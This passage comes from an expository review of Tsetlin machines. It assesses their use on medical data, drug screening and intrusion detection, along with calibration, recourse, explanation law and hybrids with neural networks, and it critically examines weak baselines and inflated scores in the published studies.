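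For such institutions, the other readable models look stronger on present evidence. EBMs are more accurate on most of the tables where anyone has compared the two. Optimal trees and rule lists have a penalty on size and a proof that no model of the same form fits the training data better, while a Tsetlin machine has neither and can produce different clauses on each run. A lender or hospital that wants a readable model should try an EBM and a sparse tree first. But the evidence against Tsetlin machines is thin, because it comes from a few small tables and some lightly tuned baselines. TabArena accepts new entries, and testing a well-tuned Tsetlin machine on its 51 datasets would provide much better evidence.

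## Case studies in medicine and other consequential decisions

Researchers have tested Tsetlin machines on hospital records and on data about heartbeats, infections, drug molecules and attacks on medical devices. In the retrospective studies below, the machines classified data that had already been collected and labelled, and their outputs did not affect anyone. None of the studies reports use outside the research team, and there appears to be no published account of a Tsetlin machine in routine use for decisions about treatment, credit, hiring or bail.

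### Allergies in hospital records

The first medical application came in the same year as the Tsetlin machine. In *Using the Tsetlin Machine to Learn Human-Interpretable Rules for High-Accuracy Text Categorization*, Berge, Granmo and colleagues (2018) trained a machine to find patients with allergies from the text of their hospital records. Anaesthetists need this information before an operation, but it can be hard to find in years of notes full of abbreviations and misspellings.

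A doctor can easily check a clause such as "rash AND reaction AND penicillin", but the paper's training example shows how such clauses can go wrong. The clause "reacts AND Voltaren" fires on the record of a patient without an allergy. Because that record contains the word "not", Type II feedback adds the literal NOT "not" to the clause. This corrects the error, but the clause will now miss any allergic patient whose record contains "not" anywhere.

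The machine had 500 clauses and 38,876 features. These are its F1 scores alongside those of some other methods:

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 69.9% |
| Logistic regression | 69.6% |
| Tsetlin machine | 69.3% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 67.2% |
| Random forest | 58.9% |
| Decision tree | 57.9% |

The margins of error are about seven or eight points, so the top three are effectively tied. Two of them are simple linear methods, so the clauses brought no gain in accuracy over models that are also fairly easy to read. In a longer run, the machine's accuracy peaked at 79.1% but later settled around 70%. Berge and colleagues hoped to build the method into a system that supports clinical decisions.

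### Premature heartbeats

*Interpretable Tsetlin Machine-based Premature Ventricular Contraction Identification* (2023) uses a Tsetlin machine to detect extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. It reports performance comparable to that of convolutional neural networks on the MIT-BIH database, a standard public collection of electrocardiograms. It also presents the machine's patterns as diagrams that a doctor can compare with the electrocardiogram.

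Electrocardiograms suit clauses better than most images do, because a position in the trace relative to the heartbeat has a medical meaning. But the database contains half-hour recordings from only 47 people, made in the 1970s. Matching a neural network on these recordings doesn't show how a Tsetlin machine would perform on the noisy output of a modern wearable monitor.

### Which bacteria are causing an infection

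Peritoneal dialysis, which cleans the blood of people with kidney failure through the lining of the abdomen, sometimes leads to a dangerous infection called peritonitis. Laboratories can take days to grow and identify the bacteria, and doctors have to choose an antibiotic before then. In *Prediction of the infecting organism in peritoneal dialysis patients with acute peritonitis*, Tarasyuk, Gorbenko and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the type of bacteria from immune markers in the abdominal fluid.

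They used samples from 82 patients admitted to a Cardiff hospital between 2008 and 2016. A single machine choosing among five possible answers was right about 60% of the time, so they split the problem into four yes/no questions, each with its own machine. The last column below shows what anyone could score by always giving the more common answer:

| Question | Patients | Tsetlin machine | Neural network | Always the more common answer |
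|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will bacteria grow in the laboratory? | 82 | 92.6% | 81.8% | 76.8% |
| Are they Gram-positive or Gram-negative? | 63 | 92.1% | 69.9% | 73.0% |
| If Gram-positive, are they streptococcal? | 46 | 93.6% | 71.6% | 67.4% |
| If not, are they coagulase-negative staphylococci? | 31 | 100% | 67.6% | 67.7% |

The neural network is a weak baseline. On two of the four questions, it did no better than always predicting the more common answer. It had 13,000 hidden units, chosen to match the number of automata in the Tsetlin machine, but was trained on data from at most 82 patients. Logistic regression or a small decision tree would have been a more useful comparison.

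The Tsetlin machine's scores are probably somewhat too high as well. Tarasyuk and colleagues chose the value of s that performed best for each question, which can easily inflate the scores when there are so few patients. Errors also add up for a patient who needs all four answers. If the four machines' mistakes are independent, the chance that every answer is correct is about 80%.

The readability of the result is more impressive. The researchers drew each clause as a grid with a row for each marker, coloured blue where the patient's level must lie, red where it must not, and white where it doesn't matter. For one patient, three clauses supported a Gram-negative infection and none supported a Gram-positive one. After pruning, 16 clauses about eight markers separated the two types with 95% accuracy, and a doctor could realistically read a model of that size.

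The exact figure is 95.24%, or 60 of the group's 63 patients, so it appears to include the patients on whom the machine was trained. It therefore can't show how well the short model would work on new patients. Tarasyuk and colleagues ask for validation on independent groups of patients.

### Drug molecules

A chemist searching for a new drug may have millions of candidate molecules but enough money to test only a few hundred. Software can rank the molecules by how likely they are to act on a particular protein. In *The Tsetlin Machine: A "Third Way" in QSAR Modeling*, Clarke, Granmo and colleagues (2026) tested Tsetlin machines on this task for five proteins: three opioid receptors and two liver enzymes that break down drugs.

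This is the most careful comparison among the applied studies. The researchers tuned every model by the same procedure, repeated the cross-validation, and counted the Tsetlin machine as better only if it beat both a random forest and XGBoost by a statistically significant margin. The results depended heavily on how they described the molecules:

| Description of the molecule | Better | Equivalent | Worse |
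|---|---|---|---|
| Which chemical fragments it contains | 23 | 12 | 0 |
| Numerical properties, cut into bits | 15 | 13 | 12 |

The first row should probably add up to 40, as the second does, so some comparisons seem to be missing. Even so, the difference between the rows fits the earlier results on tabular data. A molecule either contains a fragment or doesn't, so Booleanisation loses no information. Chemists can also interpret clauses about fragments, and the fragments that counted most for one opioid receptor agreed with what they already knew about how drugs bind to it.

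The Tsetlin machine used 800 clauses in the comparison, and each of the other methods used 100 trees. For one liver enzyme, only 1.4% of the molecules were active, and a random forest was better than the Tsetlin machine at picking them out. A mistake here wastes a laboratory test, but the test reveals the mistake, so a ranking method can be wrong much more often than a system that chooses a patient's treatment and still be useful.

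### Attacks on medical devices

Jaiswal, Andersen and colleagues used a Tsetlin machine to detect cyberattacks on connected medical devices in *On-Device Interpretable Tsetlin Machine-Based Intrusion Detection for Secure IoMT* (2026). The public dataset contains about 550,000 records of traffic on a test network, sorted into normal traffic and four stages of an attack. They report a macro F1 score (the average over the five classes) of 97.83%, compared with 95.11% for a random forest and 87.29% for a neural network.

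The Tsetlin machine's lead is probably an artefact of how Jaiswal and colleagues measured it. About 72% of the records belong to the first stage of an attack, reconnaissance, and only 2% to the third, in which the attacker moves from one device to another. For the Tsetlin machine, they added synthetic records until all classes were the same size, then cross-validated on the balanced data. For the other models, they kept the original records and gave rare classes more weight.

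The published table of errors allows an estimate of the effect. The machine misclassified 1.5% of reconnaissance records as third-stage. If the classes are equally common, 94% of its third-stage alarms are correct. But in 100,000 records with the original proportions, the same error rates would give about 2,200 correct third-stage alarms and 1,350 false ones, so only 62% would be correct. The macro F1 score would fall to about 92%, below the random forest's.

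Jaiswal and colleagues also ran the trained machine on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card. This showed that the machine can run on a small device, but it was classifying stored records and wasn't deployed in a hospital. The Tsetlin machine took 230 microseconds per record, compared with 18 for the random forest and 0.26 for a single decision tree. Jaiswal and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test the explanations on users.

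Their examples show that vote counts need careful interpretation. The machine correctly recognised a normal record with 20 votes and a record of data theft with only 8. Its largest margin in these examples was on a reconnaissance record that it misclassified, with 32 votes for the wrong class and 7 for the right one.

### Probabilities that mean what they say

Someone who has to act on a prediction needs to know how likely it is to be wrong. A model is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. For example, among patients whom it gives an 80% risk of infection, about 80% should be infected. A doctor can then set risk thresholds for treating, ordering another test, or waiting. The usual measure of calibration, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. If a model is 90% confident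 about 100 cases and gets 80 of them right, the gap for that group is 10 points.

Abeyrathna, El Mekkaoui and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilistic Tsetlin Machine*, changed the counters so that the machine could produce such probabilities. The machine stores a probability for each state a counter could be in, and feedback shifts these stored probabilities instead of moving the counter.

Take a counter with four states, which includes its literal in states 3 and 4, and let s be 4. Training starts with equal probabilities for the two middle states. If the clause fires and the literal is true, Type I feedback moves the counter up with probability 0.75:

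| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Chance of including the literal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before feedback | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| After feedback | 0 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 87.5% |

To classify a new case, the program picks a state for every counter at random according to these probabilities, which gives one set of clauses. It does this perhaps 100 times and averages the predictions. If the sampled sets classify a case differently, the averaged prediction is uncertain.

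On an artificial problem with two features, the probabilistic Tsetlin machine gave high uncertainty estimates in regions with no training examples, as intended. So did a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for estimating uncertainty. A neural network that estimated uncertainty by randomly switching off units gave confident predictions there. The difference matters in medicine, where a patient may be unlike any in the training data.

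The only test on real data used the Iris flower dataset. The calibration error was 0.0099 for the probabilistic Tsetlin machine, 0.0063 for the Gaussian process, 0.0074 for a random forest and 0.0100 for the neural network. The test set contained just 30 flowers, so getting one more wrong could change the error by 0.03, several times the differences between the methods. The test is therefore too small to rank the methods, and it provides little evidence about calibration on noisy medical or financial data.

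The method has two drawbacks. With 200 states, each counter needs 200 stored probabilities instead of one small integer, so the digit classifier with 31 million automata would need more than 6 billion numbers. The clauses also no longer have a fixed form. A reader sees, for example, that a clause includes a literal 87.5% of the time, which is harder to use than a plain rule. *Uncertainty Quantification in the Tsetlin Machine* takes a simpler approach and derives a probability score from the votes of an ordinary machine.

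### Advice on changing the outcome

*Recourse* is advice on what a person, such as a rejected applicant, could change to get a different decision. Most methods look for the smallest change that would reverse the model's output. This advice can be fragile, because an applicant who barely crosses the threshold may fall back below it after a small change in income or an update to the model.

In June 2026, Abeyrathna and colleagues, who work at the Norwegian risk-management company DNV, proposed TRUST, which lets the user ask for a particular level of confidence. If x is the person's current record, x′ a changed record and M(x′) the model's probability of a favourable decision, the method looks for the

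smallest distance between x and x′ such that M(x′) is within ε of the target τ

With τ = 0.85 and ε = 0.1, the probabilistic Tsetlin machine must give the changed record a probability between 75% and 95%. The program tries 300 candidate records, using earlier results to choose the next ones.

In the main example, the model uses old records of breast-cancer operations to predict whether a patient will survive for five years. One patient is 56 and has nine lymph nodes containing cancer. An important clause in favour of survival is "age at most 73 AND at most 4 affected nodes". The program suggests reducing the number of nodes to four for a target of 50%, and to two for a target of 85%.

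Both suggestions satisfy the clause, but there is a 22.5% chance that a sampled version will require at most three nodes, in which case only the second works. Readers can therefore see why the second suggestion is safer, which they couldn't learn from a method that only lists changed features.

This is useless as advice because no patient can choose to have had fewer cancerous nodes. The general formula allows the user to exclude impossible changes, and a real system would depend on someone doing so. It would also have to account for causal links between features, since paying off one debt with another loan may improve one feature and worsen two others.

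The researchers compared TRUST with two earlier methods, Wachter and GrowingSpheres, which they applied to a small neural network. They used ten test cases for each of four datasets. In the table, "size" is the distance between the old and new records, and "held up" is the share of slightly altered copies of the new record that still got the favourable decision.

| Method | Iris: size | Iris: confidence | Iris: held up | Surgery: size | Surgery: confidence | Surgery: held up |
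|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 0.471 | 77% | 97% | 0.346 | 50% | 75% |
| GrowingSpheres | 0.396 | 58% | 82% | 0.320 | 50% | 67% |
| TRUST, target 50% | 0.366 | 42% | 22% | 0.277 | 88% | 100% |
| TRUST, target 85% | 0.507 | 78% | 93% | 0.099 | 92% | 100% |

Asking for 85% confidence made the suggestions more robust than either earlier method did on three of the four datasets. With a 50% target, the average confidence on Iris was 42%, which is within the 10-point tolerance but too low to change the decision. On the surgery records, the search with the same target reached 88% and suggested a larger change than it did for the 85% target, so it had evidently missed a better answer.

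The methods also used different models, so each "confidence" comes from a different source. The robustness test altered the person's record slightly but did not retrain the model. An applicant who spends a year following the advice might then be assessed by a retrained model with different rules. A lender could solve this by promising to honour the advice for a fixed period, whatever kind of model it uses.

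### What the law requires

The European Union and the United States both require lenders to give explanations, but neither requires them to use an interpretable model. The two differ in what an explanation must contain.

The EU's AI Act classes many uses of AI in credit scoring, hiring, insurance, policing and the courts as high-risk, along with many medical devices. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system, understand its limits and override it. Article 86 gives people significantly harmed by a decision the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies to most of the listed uses, but not to medical devices as such. A post-hoc explanation of a neural network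 could in principle satisfy all three articles.

Under the Act's original timetable, most of these duties were to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit and hiring, and until August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products.

EU data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian woman whom a phone company had refused a contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. It suggested that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

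So a lender couldn't comply just by printing out 800 clauses, even though they are exactly what the model computes. It would have to extract the part that matters to the applicant. The court's suggestion resembles the answers that recourse methods produce.

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, applicants who are refused credit in the United States have a right to the specific principal reasons. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary says that the reasons must describe the factors the lender actually considered, and that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. It doesn't require the lender to explain how a factor counted against the applicant or what would have changed the decision. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau pointed out in 2022 that the rule has no exemption for complex algorithms.

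The accuracy requirement favours readable models. Rudin's objection to imitations applies here, because reasons taken from an imitation might include a factor that the lender's model didn't use. But a Tsetlin machine doesn't automatically produce a list of principal reasons. One method in the commentary is to find the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below average. This is easy with a scorecard or an EBM, where every factor has its own points. But if a Tsetlin machine has a clause with a weight of 5 that requires both "income under $30,000" and "two missed payments", someone has to decide how to divide the 5 votes between them.

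### Clauses that rely on a neural network

A scan or a long document does not come with a list of meaningful yes/no facts. One solution is to have a neural network detect named features, such as "irregular edge", and have the Tsetlin machine's clauses make the decision from them.

Suppose a network examines a mammogram and gives a score of 0.91 for "mass" and 0.54 for "irregular edge". Each feature counts as true above 0.5. The decision depends on two clauses:

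| Clause | Vote | Edge score 0.54 | Edge score 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mass AND irregular edge | for a biopsy | fires | doesn't fire |
| mass AND NOT irregular edge | against a biopsy | doesn't fire | fires |
| Vote sum | | +1 | −1 |

Anyone can read these clauses, and they accurately explain the last step of the decision. But a different scanner might lower the edge score from 0.54 to 0.49 and reverse the decision, and the clauses can't explain why the network gave either score. If the network is right about each feature 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets both features right in only about 90% of cases. The vote sum doesn't reflect this risk, because the clauses receive the same true-or-false input whether the score is 0.54 or 0.99.

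The division is still useful if people can check the features. A radiologist who disagrees about the edge can correct that one feature and see what the clauses then output. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) tested this idea with neural networks in both halves. The first half predicted named features of knee X-rays or bird photographs, and the second made the final prediction from those features alone. Accuracy was competitive with that of ordinary networks, and correcting the features by hand improved it. The method is expensive in medicine because the training images need labels for every feature as well as for the final answer.

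Doctors can't check a clause against a patient if its features have no names. A clause that requires "network output 212" is formally an AND-rule, but no doctor can tell whether output 212 is true of a patient. Drug molecules are at the other extreme, because ordinary software can determine with certainty whether a molecule contains a particular fragment.

Published hybrids that use Tsetlin machines include *CTM-UNet* (2025), which combines convolutional clauses with a neural network to mark regions in images, and *Enhanced Cervical Cancer Classification using Convolutional Tsetlin Machines with Transfer Learning* (2026), which classifies images of cervical smears.

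The clearest measurements come from text classification, where Gao and colleagues added keywords to each article from a cluster of similar articles. On AG News, accuracy was 92.4% when Top2Vec, a topic-finding method, formed the clusters, 94.1% with a smaller BERT model and 94.8% with a larger one. The final classifier was an ordinary Tsetlin machine each time, so the differences came from the clustering step, which is opaque. If BERT puts an article in the wrong cluster, the Tsetlin machine will apply its clauses correctly, but to keywords that don't belong to the article.

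### Training clauses to imitate a network

Another possibility is *distillation*, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Those outputs contain more information than plain labels. If a network gives an image a 70% chance of being a 7 and a 25% chance of being a 1, its output also shows that the two digits look alike. After training, the small model makes decisions without the network. If the network still makes the decisions, the clauses are only a post-hoc explanation.

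*A Novel Approach To Implementing Knowledge Distillation In Tsetlin Machines* (2025) reports that a small Tsetlin machine can become significantly more accurate by learning from a larger Tsetlin machine. Nobody appears to have published measurements of clauses distilled directly from a neural network's predictions. The nearest evidence is the experiment with keywords from GPT-4o's example texts, in which the finished classifier ran without a language model but performed much worse than BERT on single sentences.
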